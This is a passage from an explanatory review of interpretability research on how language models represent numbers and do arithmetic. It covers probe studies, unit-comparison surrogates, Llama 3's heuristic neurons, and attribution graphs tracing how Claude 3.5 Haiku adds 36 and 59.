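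On average, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, and string distance alone explained 21%. Together they explained 73%, so string distance accounted for some variation that numerical distance did not. Writing the numbers as int(200) or str(200), which in programming mark a whole number and a piece of text, shifted the ratings in the expected directions, but both distances still had an effect. String distance also mattered more in unfamiliar notation. For Llama 3.1 70B, it explained about 11% of the variation for ordinary numbers and 37% for the same numbers in base 4.

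These similarity judgments are not errors in themselves, because there is no correct answer to how similar 200 and 100 are. Marjieh and colleagues therefore added a task with a correct answer. In one example, the target is a compound at about 785 parts per million, and the model must choose the closer of two test tubes, at 685 and 791. The second is much closer, but 685 shares more digits with 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of these three-digit problems and 47% of five-digit ones. For GPT-4o the figures were 0.02% and 0.41%.

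Spelling may not explain all of these mistakes. The wrong tube in the three-digit problems was always exactly 100 below the target, and in some problems the right tube was nearly as far away. A model that represents size only roughly would get some of those wrong too, but it would be unlikely to choose 685 over 791 when the target is 785.

### Numbers in different notations

Scientific notation separates a number's value from its spelling more sharply, since 5.7 × 10² and 570 are the same number but look different. Yuchi and colleagues ran the mixed-notation test described earlier for Llama 3.1 on six other open models too. They trained a probe for each model on 8,000 pairs, gave the model one solved example, and tested both on 1,600 new pairs. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on the task) in two ways. One used only the correct answers, while the other also rewarded the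 model for activations from which a probe could identify the larger number.

| Model | Probe | Model's answers | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the probe's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
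| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

The probes were much more accurate than the models' answers, but they had learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, while the models were given one example. Training the models on the same pairs raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, which closed most of the gap. So the models seem to have already had the information but not learned to use it for this question.

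Two of the models, Llama 2 and Mistral, seem to have hardly compared the numbers. They almost always chose the second number, which was also the correct choice in the solved example. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the example, Llama 2 always chose the first. Its accuracy of about 50% therefore doesn't measure its ability to compare magnitudes.

Adding the probe's objective raised the average by another 3.2 points, to 94.8%. About half of that gain came from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Llama 3.1 got slightly worse, possibly by chance. Yuchi and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence that better internal representations cause better answers. But the probe's objective also trains the models on which number is larger, so the gain may simply come from this extra training on the right answer.

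Accuracy also depended on how close the two numbers were. With up to five solved examples, the small models still scored near chance when the numbers differed by less than about 7%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 94% and 92% overall with one example, got 75 to 85% of these close pairs right.

### Quantities with units

Units add another step, because a model has to combine each number with the size of its unit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) studies questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" in seven open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. The questions cover lengths and masses in metric units, imperial units and mixtures of the two.

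They measured how close each comparison was with what they call the quantity margin. For numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ with units of size $s_1$ and $s_2$, it is

$$QM = \log r_1 - \log r_2 + \log s_1 - \log s_2$$

The margin uses base-10 logarithms and is positive when the first quantity is larger and negative when the second is. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with the metre as the base unit, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. In every model, accuracy was high when the margin was far from zero and fell steeply near zero.

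The formula can also be grouped into a number difference, $\log r_1 - \log r_2$, and a unit difference, $\log s_1 - \log s_2$. In the example these are about +1.96 and −2. The larger number is on the left and the larger unit on the right, so the two cues conflict. Sasaki and colleagues propose that models weigh such cues against each other without converting both quantities to a common unit.

To test this, the researchers built surrogate models, simple formulas that predict a language model's preference as a weighted sum of a few chosen inputs. The preference is the average log-probability per token of answering with the first quantity, minus the same figure for the second. They fitted the weights on 20,000 comparisons and tested each surrogate on 5,000 others. $R^2$ is the share of variation in the preference that a surrogate explains. It is zero for a formula that always predicts the average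 and can be negative for a worse one. The results below are for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, and "near the boundary" means margins between −0.2 and 0.2.

| Inputs to the surrogate | $R^2$, all pairs | $R^2$, near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| True quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact number and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Signs of the number and unit differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |
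| Thresholds on the number and unit differences | 0.836 | 0.749 |

The signed surrogate uses only which side has the larger number and which has the larger unit, yet it predicts the model's preference much better than the true margin does. The improvement comes from reducing the number and unit differences to their signs, and not just from separating numbers from units, because the exact differences predict the preference little better than the margin does.

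Different metric units of length differ by at least a factor of ten, so two nearly equal lengths in different units always have conflicting cues. The signed surrogate makes the same prediction for 110 cm against 1.2 m as for 130 cm against 1.2 m, although 1.2 m is longer only in the first pair. If the surrogate predicts the model's answers well on such pairs, the model is barely responding to the difference between 110 and 130.

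The margin's 0.022 is weak evidence against conversion, because a model that converted units perfectly would switch its preference abruptly at a margin of zero, and a straight line fitted across all margins would fit that switch poorly. The sign of the true margin would have been a fairer test, but no surrogate used it. The 0.763 is stronger evidence, but pairs in the same unit, such as 1.1 m and 1.2 m, may have raised it if the test set included them. For those pairs, the sign of the number difference gives the correct answer. A model that solved them but was undecided on mixed-unit pairs would also fit the signed surrogate well. It would still be bad at close comparisons between units, but it would not be following a rule based on signs.

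Lengths that mixed metric and imperial units were an exception. Over all pairs, the signed surrogate did worse than the true margin (0.703 against 0.777), and near the boundary both were slightly below zero. Thresholds still did better than either, at 0.851 over all pairs and 0.303 near the boundary. The signed surrogate probably did worse because some of these units are close in size. A yard is 0.91 m, for example, so knowing only that a metre is longer than a yard is little help in comparing two lengths.

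Sasaki and colleagues then intervened on the model's activations using distributed alignment search. This method learns which directions in the activations correspond to a chosen variable, so that researchers can replace the variable's value with its value from another prompt. For example, comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m gives a number difference of +1.96 and a unit difference of −2. If the unit difference is replaced with the value from a prompt where both lengths are in metres, which is 0, the total becomes +1.96 and the model should choose the first length.

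In Qwen3-4B-Base, the answer matched the prediction in 88 to 96% of cases across the tabulated layers and training runs, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, where all the necessary information has appeared in the input. Interventions on the two quantities in a common unit, or on the four separate numbers and unit sizes, also beat chance but were less accurate. The same ranking held across models and unit systems.

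This is good evidence that the number and unit differences affect the answer, but it is as consistent with a precise method as with heuristics. The researchers predicted each answer by adding the two exact differences and checking the sign, which is the correct rule for comparing quantities. A model that followed this rule with some noise would pass the test and also make most of its mistakes when the two quantities are close. The researchers say their methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism.

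All of these models answered immediately, without written reasoning. Sasaki and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers. Asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm and chose correctly. For 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, it also began with a conversion, but then added that 0.047 mm was a tiny fraction of a millimetre.

### Representation or use

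A model can get a comparison wrong because its activations represent the numbers inaccurately, or because it doesn't use accurate information properly. The pattern of errors can help distinguish these causes. Imprecise representations of size should cause mistakes mainly between nearly equal numbers, whereas misuse of accurate information can cause mistakes however far apart the numbers are.

By this standard, GPT-2's errors on wars that "ended in" a year and Llama 2's tendency to copy the position of the example's answer are both faults in use. The errors on close quantities with different units look more like imprecision, though noise in the final step could produce the same pattern. The test-tube errors are harder to classify. Marjieh and colleagues found that a probe trained to read numerical distance from Llama 3.1 8B also picked up some string distance, which suggests that the representation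 itself mixes the two. But the two measures overlap, since 341 and 342 are close by either one, so even a perfect numerical probe would pick up some string distance.

Studies of arithmetic disagree about whether errors come from how models represent numbers. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) read the values of numbers almost perfectly from the vectors that models look up for their input tokens. The small remaining inaccuracies explained a large portion of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic, and adjusting the vectors to more closely fit the pattern that encodes the values reduced those errors. This supports the view that faulty representations cause errors.

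*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) suggests that models can represent a correct result but fail to use it. Probes found the correct result in the models' activations in 57% of subtraction errors, 26% of multiplication errors and 94% of division errors. In Llama 3.2 3B, particular layers often replaced a correct result from the previous layer with a wrong one. The differences between operations suggest that neither faulty representation nor faulty use explains all arithmetic errors.

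Probes alone cannot settle which information a model uses. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced the use directly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they asked for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The model's activations place numbers along a curve, which other researchers have described as a helix, but for this task the position along a single straight direction was enough to control the answer. One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second and writes it along a separate direction. The vector there then contains

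$$v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular directions, and each $f$ converts a number into a distance along its direction.

MLP neurons in layer 14 then compare the two numbers within limited ranges, or detect which range they fall in. Neurons in layer 15 combine these results and respond differently depending on whether the second number is larger or smaller. Patching activations from one comparison into another changed which position the model chose. For example, when Hindupur and colleagues copied activations from a comparison of 60 and 10 into one of 3 and 10, the model answered 3 rather than 60. The copied activations evidently encoded that the first number was larger, and the model then read that number from the prompt.

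The researchers tested only pairs that differed by at least 10 and had different first digits, which excluded the close comparisons on which other models fail most. They showed that this route can control the answer but did not rule out others. Within those limits, the study gives some support to both descriptions of how models compute. The neurons in layer 14 behave like heuristics, each useful over part of the range, while the layer 15 neurons that combine their outputs come close to a rule that works for every pair tested.

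## Neurons that vote on the answer in Llama 3

Comparing two numbers has only two possible answers, but a subtraction such as 226−68 has hundreds, and the model must give the right one the highest logit. In October 2024, Nikankin and colleagues proposed an explanation of how Llama 3 8B does this, which they presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In their account, the bag of heuristics consists of a few thousand neurons, each of which slightly raises the logits of answers that fit a simple pattern in the numbers. Around the same time, other researchers used the same phrase for a network trained on the board game Othello.

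### Where the answer forms

An earlier study had already mapped where in a network arithmetic happens. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, asked GPT-J questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" and used activation patching. They copied the output of one attention block or one MLP at a time from a run with different operands, and measured how far this moved probability from one result to the other. Nikankin's group later used the same measure. If $r$ is the right answer to the current prompt and $r'$ the right answer to the prompt that supplies the activation, the effect is

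$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

where $P$ is the probability before patching and $P^*$ the probability after it. Suppose patching raises $r'$ from 1% to 3% and lowers $r$ from 90% to 60%. The first ratio is 3, the second is 1.5, and the effect is 1.25. Because the measure uses ratios, the small rise counts for more than the large fall, and a component can score highly without changing the model's answer. This seems not to have distorted the later study much, since Nikankin and colleagues found that the same components stood out when they used logits.

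The components with large effects in GPT-J were the first-layer MLP at the operands, the attention blocks at the last token in layers 11 to 18, and the MLPs at the last token around layer 20. This suggests that early layers process each number, attention carries the numbers to the end of the prompt, and late MLPs produce the result.

But the late MLPs might only have been passing the operands along. To check, Stolfo and colleagues swapped questions that had the same result, such as 25+7 and 14+18. A component that carries the operands should still have an effect, because the operands differ, but one that carries the result should have almost none. On a logarithmic scale, the MLPs in the second half of the network at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLPs when the results differed, and 4.4% when they were equal. The share fell similarly in three other models. The effect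 of attention hardly changed, as one would expect if attention moves operands.

Two more controls showed that these late MLPs do not simply handle all numeric outputs. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt, and 4.2% when it answered factual questions, such as which country has Paris as its capital. Fine-tuning Pythia 2.8B on problems with three numbers raised the late MLPs' share from 13.5% to 24.7%, and the model reached about 40% accuracy on those problems.

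*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that this kind of analysis cannot explain in detail how the model produces the final token. A late MLP could be looking up a stored sum, applying a rule of thumb or carrying out one step of an algorithm, and patching the whole MLP would give much the same result in each case.

### From layers to single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues therefore examined individual neurons. Their prompts had four tokens: a number from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operators, a second number and an equals sign. They kept only problems that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and whose answer was a single token, which excluded negative results and anything above 1,000. The findings apply to problems that the model answers in one forward pass, and do not show how it writes a 20-digit answer.

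The part of the circuit that moves information is small. One attention head in layer 16 copies the first operand to the last position, one in layer 15 copies the second, and one in layer 2 copies the operator. Addition, subtraction and division each needed six heads in all, while multiplication needed 20. When the researchers blocked earlier heads from bringing information to the positions these three heads read from, the circuit worked as well as before. Each of the three heads therefore carries information about only one token, and the equals sign is the first position with information about both operands.

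The first-layer MLP adds some information about each number. One of its neurons fires for numbers above 100 and another for numbers ending in 8. A third fires for numbers near 17 or near 170, which are close in spelling but not in value.

The earlier probe could read the answer only at the last position and only from layer 16 onward, so the researchers concentrated on the MLPs in the second half of the network. They patched each neuron there separately and ranked the neurons by effect. Keeping the top 200 in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness and gave 3,200 neurons per operator. The sets for different operators overlapped by only 54% on average, so the researchers treated them as four separate circuits.

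They then plotted how strongly each neuron fired for every pair of operands, with the first operand on one axis and the second on the other. A neuron that responds to an even first operand produces stripes. One that responds to sums around 250 produces a diagonal band, since 100+150 and 200+50 have the same sum. The researchers defined five types of heuristic from plots like these.

| Type | What the neuron responds to | Example from Llama 3 8B |
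|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or result within an interval | Layer 31, neuron 9208: sums from 240 to 270 |
| Modulo | A particular remainder after division | Layer 30, neuron 9988: products divisible by 13 |
| Pattern | Particular digits in particular places | Layer 31, neuron 2919: sums with 6 as the tens digit |
| Identical operands | Two equal numbers | Layer 30, neuron 8806: a number minus itself |
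| Multi-result | A small set of unrelated quotients | Layer 24, neuron 9306: quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Some of these rules are surprisingly exact. The ten numbers that neuron 9988 promotes most strongly, including 585, 936 and 637, are all multiples of 13.

An automatic procedure then assigned neurons to heuristics. To test whether a neuron matches the rule "the sum is between 240 and 270", it compares all the prompts that satisfy the rule with the same number of prompts from the top of the neuron's own ranking. If the two lists overlap by at least 60%, the procedure labels the neuron with that heuristic. For rules about the result, the ranking also accounts for how much the neuron's output vector favours the right answer. The procedure gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons.

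That figure depends on which rules the researchers thought to include and on the 60% threshold, which they chose by estimating errors by hand. The threshold is strict for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. Half of all numbers are even, so a neuron with no preference for even numbers would overlap by about 50% with the rule "the first operand is even". A neuron at 60% has some preference for even numbers, but the rule would describe it poorly.

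The labels can also be less precise than the neurons. The ten numbers that neuron 9208 favours most are 250 to 259, but its listed labels are sums from 240 to 270, sums from 250 to 300, and sums with 5 as the tens digit. Each label is roughly right but too broad. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they imposed human categories on the model, and they suggest that the remaining 9% of neurons might also belong to the bag of heuristics if anyone could work out what those neurons respond to.

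### 226−68 as a vote

The paper's running example is 226−68, which is 158. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output vector promotes the tokens in that range. This narrows the answer to 31 numbers, and other neurons have to single out 158.

The table below shows how they could. The first rule belongs to the real neuron. The other three are of types the researchers found, but the choice of these three and all the logits are invented for illustration.

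| Rule | 158 | 168 | 156 | 157 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result from 150 to 180 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Result is even | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Result ends in 8 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Tens digit is 5 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |

158 is the only number that all four rules favour. Its score is 1 higher than that of 168, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable. In the real model, many more neurons each contribute a small amount.

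The example also shows why removing a rule may or may not change the answer. Without the rule for even results, 158 still leads by 1. Without the rule for the tens digit, 158 ties with 168 and 178, and without the range rule it ties with 258.

Not every neuron in the bag votes for answers. Neuron 360 in layer 16 fires when the second operand of a subtraction ends in 8, such as 68, but the tokens its vector promotes most, such as 369, 271 and 761, have no obvious connection to the result. Nikankin and colleagues call such neurons indirect heuristics and think that many of them provide information for later layers. If so, the bag is partly ordered, because some neurons have to fire before the ones that depend on them, even though the votes can be added in any order.

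A more serious gap is that the heuristic labels describe when a neuron fires and which answers it favours, but not how it combines the operands. For 226 − 68, a neuron that fires when the result is between 150 and 180 must respond to the difference between the two numbers, so the label leaves much of the subtraction unexplained. A rough estimate would be enough for a range this wide. The neuron could subtract a signal for the size of the second number from a signal for the size of the first, and fire when the outcome falls within a band. The last digit of the result requires different information, such as each operand's remainder after division by 10. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) sorted 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by how regularly they fire as the sum increases. Other researchers take such regular firing as a sign of an algorithm.

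### Removing neurons by rule and by prompt

The labels only describe correlations. To test whether the neurons cause the right answers, Nikankin and colleagues first switched off all the neurons with a given label. For each heuristic, they compared 100 prompts that matched it with 100 that didn't, such as 226−68 and 227−68 for the rule "the first operand is even". They used only prompts the model had answered correctly. Accuracy on matching prompts fell by an average of 29 points, from 95% to about 66%. For most heuristics, accuracy fell less on the prompts that didn't match.

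The researchers give two reasons the model still got about two thirds of the matching prompts right. Some neurons don't fire on every prompt their label covers, and several heuristics support each answer, so the others can often make up for the loss.

In the second experiment, they listed, for each prompt, the heuristics that the operands and the right answer satisfied, then switched off the neurons that fitted those heuristics best, up to a set number. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons from heuristics that the prompt did not match. The same was true of Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and the effect was stronger in the 70B model than in the two older ones.

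These results are good evidence that the model isn't recalling memorised sums, because the labels predicted which problems it would do worse on. Removing stored answers would have lowered accuracy on scattered problems instead.

The results are weaker evidence against an algorithm. A neuron for results between 250 and 300 is probably almost inactive on 226−68, so setting it to zero changes little under any theory of how the model subtracts. The second experiment drew its random neurons from heuristics of this kind. A better control, here and in Transluce's test, would remove neurons that are equally active on the prompt but lack a matching label.

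A digit-by-digit procedure could also pass both tests. If one group of neurons computes the last digit, removing the neurons for results ending in 8 will make the model fail on problems whose answers end in 8. Baeumel and colleagues found groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B for the units, tens and hundreds, and argue that some heuristics may be fragments of these groups. They examined the 20 neurons most sensitive to each digit position in each of ten layers. As their idea predicts, the units group included a neuron for even results, and the hundreds group included one for results from 900 to 999.

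They describe this check as small and exploratory, and the two studies' circuits differ greatly in size. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to at least one digit group, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin et al. needed. With groups that large, it is not very surprising to find a particular heuristic neuron in one of them, so it is more informative that the neurons tended to be in the group that suited their rule. Some rules do not fit a single digit position well, though. Neuron 9988's rule, for example, is whether a product is divisible by 13, which depends on all the product's digits together.

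### Why some answers are wrong

On problems of the kind studied, Llama 3 8B scored 97% for addition, 96% for subtraction, 92% for division and 84% for multiplication. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the errors. The bag might contain too few heuristics for some problems, or it might contain enough that support the right answer too weakly. Support could be weak if neurons failed to fire when they should, or if their output vectors did little to promote the right token.

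The researchers tested these explanations on 50 problems the model got right and 50 it got wrong. The first explanation failed, because the wrong answers had more matching neurons on average than the right ones. The second did slightly better, because the neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was a little lower when the model was wrong. The researchers concluded that this weak support is the main cause of the errors.

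This is weak evidence because the difference is small and we would expect it under any mechanism. A model gives a wrong answer when the right token doesn't have the highest logit, so the right token would tend to have less support on failed problems.

It also leaves out the competing answers. In the invented example, 158 could keep its total of 5 and still lose if the total for 168 rose to 6. To explain a particular error, one would have to compare the votes for the right answer with those for the number the model chose, then find the neurons responsible for the difference.

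The circuit may not contain those neurons. The researchers ranked neurons by their effect on problems the model got right, so a neuron that matters mainly when the model is wrong could have fallen outside the top 200. The GPT-2 circuits for completing names left out sources of error in much the same way. The evidence therefore supports the bag of heuristics much better as an account of how Llama 3 gets small sums right than of why it gets some wrong.

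### How the heuristics develop in training

A model could learn heuristics first and later replace them with something better, or do the reverse. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a change in Pythia-6.9B because its developers released checkpoints from throughout training, whereas Llama 3's intermediate checkpoints are not public. They compared the final checkpoint, at step 143,000, with earlier ones taken every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the first at which the model did reasonably well at arithmetic.

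The final set of heuristics built up gradually during training. At each checkpoint, some neurons already had the label they would have at the end, and their share grew as training went on. Other heuristics appeared and later lost their role, but the neurons that survived to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution at a given checkpoint.

The researchers also repeated the experiment in which they switched off neurons matched to each prompt. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, while switching off random heuristic neurons lowered it much less. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

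Even at the end of training, however, Pythia was poor at arithmetic. It got 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. It scored 75% on division, but half of those problems had the answer 0. Its training history shows that a weak model can rely on heuristics from early on and continue to do so, but not whether a model that goes on to reach 97% on addition changes its method on the way, which is the more interesting case. The comparison also leaves out the first 23,000 steps, about a sixth of the training.

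Research on multiplication suggests a similar order of learning. Deng et al., in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, found that models first learn shortcuts that depend on only a few input tokens, then add more complex patterns as training continues. For example, a short rule can predict the last digit of a product, because that digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors. Deng et al. also conclude that models build up layers of shortcuts without learning the algorithm for multiplication.

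### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

If the heuristics are the model's method for arithmetic, they should work on prompts besides the four-token ones. Stolfo and colleagues had found some early evidence of this in GPT-J. For each task, they identified the 400 most important of the 4,096 values that the layer 19 MLP outputs. Half were the same whether arithmetic questions used numerals or number words. The overlap between arithmetic and repeating a number was only 22 to 23%, and the overlap with factual questions was no greater than chance.

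Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested the idea on the heuristic neurons themselves. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and short word problems, each with a one-token answer. Accuracy varied widely with the format. These are the results for the 2,520 multiplications.

| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
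|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

The smallest model got more than three times as many products right in code as in plain symbols, so it often can multiply two numbers but doesn't when the prompt is just "a×b=". The researchers wanted to know whether models use different neurons for each format or the same neurons in different ways.

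They ranked the neurons separately for each format and looked for those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as they included more, so the most important neurons tend to be common to all formats and the less important ones more specific. In Llama 3 8B, keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLPs preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction once the circuit was large enough. Removing only those neurons quickly destroyed this performance, while removing the same number of random neurons did little. In both tests the researchers left the attention heads and earlier layers intact.

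Next, for problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying from code or words to symbols corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors and 80 to 85% of multiplication errors. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one.

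The 97% may be high simply because copying the activations carries the right answer across. They come from a run that got the answer right, and from the second half of the network, where the model is already producing the answer. The experiment shows that the neurons can produce an answer in either format, which is good evidence that the two formats share the final stage. But the heuristic neurons could have been working properly in the original run if the mistake began earlier, for instance because attention brought incomplete information about the operands to the last position.

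The shared neurons also kept their roles only in part. The researchers labelled the neurons separately in each format and grouped the labels into families, such as ranges of the result or digit patterns in an operand. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B had exactly the same families in all three formats. The figure was highest for addition, at 53.9%, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Exact agreement is a strict test because one neuron can belong to several families. By a more lenient measure, a neuron's families in any two formats overlapped by 75% on average. A neuron's label therefore describes its behaviour on one kind of prompt and may need some adjustment for another.

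Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, extended the comparison to five models from three families and to expressions with three numbers, such as 2×1+3. The circuits for calculating with numerals and with number words were similar. Spelling out the same expression without calculating it generally used a different circuit, as did grammatical tasks such as choosing between "is" and "are". In Llama 3.1 8B, however, a circuit for spelling out expressions could also do some of the calculations. The researchers had fixed the circuit's size in advance, and they suspect it included connections that weren't needed for spelling out expressions.

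Kisako and colleagues also asked the models which part of an expression such as 6+2×5 to calculate first. A person needs to know this before starting, but the circuit for this question couldn't fully do the calculations, and the circuit for calculating couldn't fully answer the question. Kisako and colleagues hypothesize that the models may handle several terms at once, possibly with a bag of heuristics, instead of working through the expression in order. A model could also determine the order of operations in one way when it calculates and in another when asked about it.

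## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The neuron labels of Nikankin and colleagues do not show how the network combines two operands. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two papers that largely explain this for one sum, 36+59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to many behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. It reports that Haiku estimates the size of the sum and separately works out its last digit, and 95 is the only number that fits both results.

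### Building the attribution graph

The researchers expected most neurons to have several unrelated roles, a view that Cammarata later disputed. They therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of stand-in for the MLPs that Goodfire later used on the greater-than task. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

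$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's reconstruction of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. The transcoder is trained to reconstruct the MLP outputs accurately while keeping few features active. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

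To study a prompt, the researchers run Haiku on it and record which features are active. They hold the attention patterns fixed and add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is a weight that is fixed for that prompt. For example, a source with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows that lead from the prompt's tokens, through the features, to the candidate answers.

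Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential nodes and arrows. The smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explains. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The transcoder copies Haiku's MLPs imperfectly, with a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The error was 11.5% for a smaller research model with 18 layers. When the transcoder replaced that model's MLPs, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text should be higher. The 50% figure may not hold for Haiku, whose transcoder had nearly twice the error.

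The error nodes guarantee that the graph's output matches Haiku's exactly on the prompt under study, so the match is not evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the stand-in and in the original model, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. The graphs also don't show why attention moves information from one position to another. This matters less for addition than for many other tasks, because attention mostly has to bring the operands to the "=". Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

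### Operand plots

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature does, the researchers ran all 10,000 prompts of this form with operands from 0 to 99 and recorded how active the feature was at the "=". An operand plot shows a feature's activity for every pair of operands, like the plots Nikankin and colleagues made for neurons. Haiku answered all 10,000 prompts correctly, and the smaller model answered 98.6% correctly.

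Different rules produce different shapes. The counts below are for ideal features that follow their labels exactly, while real ones are less tidy.

| What the feature responds to | Prompts out of 10,000 | Shape in the operand plot |
|---|---|---|
| Second operand ends in 9 | 1,000 | Ten parallel lines |
| One operand ends in 6, the other in 9 | 200 | A grid of separate points |
| Sum ends in 5 | 1,000 | Evenly spaced diagonals |
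| Sum is from 88 to 97 | 935 | One broad diagonal band |
| Sum ends in 95 | 100 | Two thin diagonals, for 95 and 195 |

The researchers used the plots to correct some of their mistakes. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because, in examples from ordinary text, numbers ending in 5 tended to follow it. Its operand plot showed that it responded only to numbers ending in 6 and 9. Transluce's neuron descriptions also came from examples in text, so they could contain the same kind of mistake. Few subjects have a complete set of 10,000 cases to check such descriptions against.

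### Two paths to 95

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for the approximate size of the operands, such as "add something near 57", activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That feature activates another for sums near 92. The last label is 92 rather than 96 because each label gives only the rough centre of a range.

The other path finds the last digit. Features for an operand ending in 6 and an operand ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The researchers call the combination feature a lookup-table feature because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table for single digits.

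Suppose that "near 92" covers the numbers from 88 to 97. The only one that ends in 5 is 95. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one with a given last digit, so the estimate of the sum can be quite poor. If it is less than 5 away from the true sum, the nearest number with the right last digit is the correct answer.

This also explains how Haiku can get the tens digit right without carrying. Its estimate uses both digits of each number, and the result, 92, is closer to 95 than to 85. If the estimate were more than 5 off, the answer would usually be wrong by exactly ten.

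Ameisen and colleagues describe three paths in the same circuit because they split the size estimate into a low-precision path and a moderate-precision path. Some features fit neither the size paths nor the last-digit path. One promotes numbers that start with 95, and another promotes "simple" numbers, such as small numbers, multiples of 100 and 360.

### Why the network needs a lookup step

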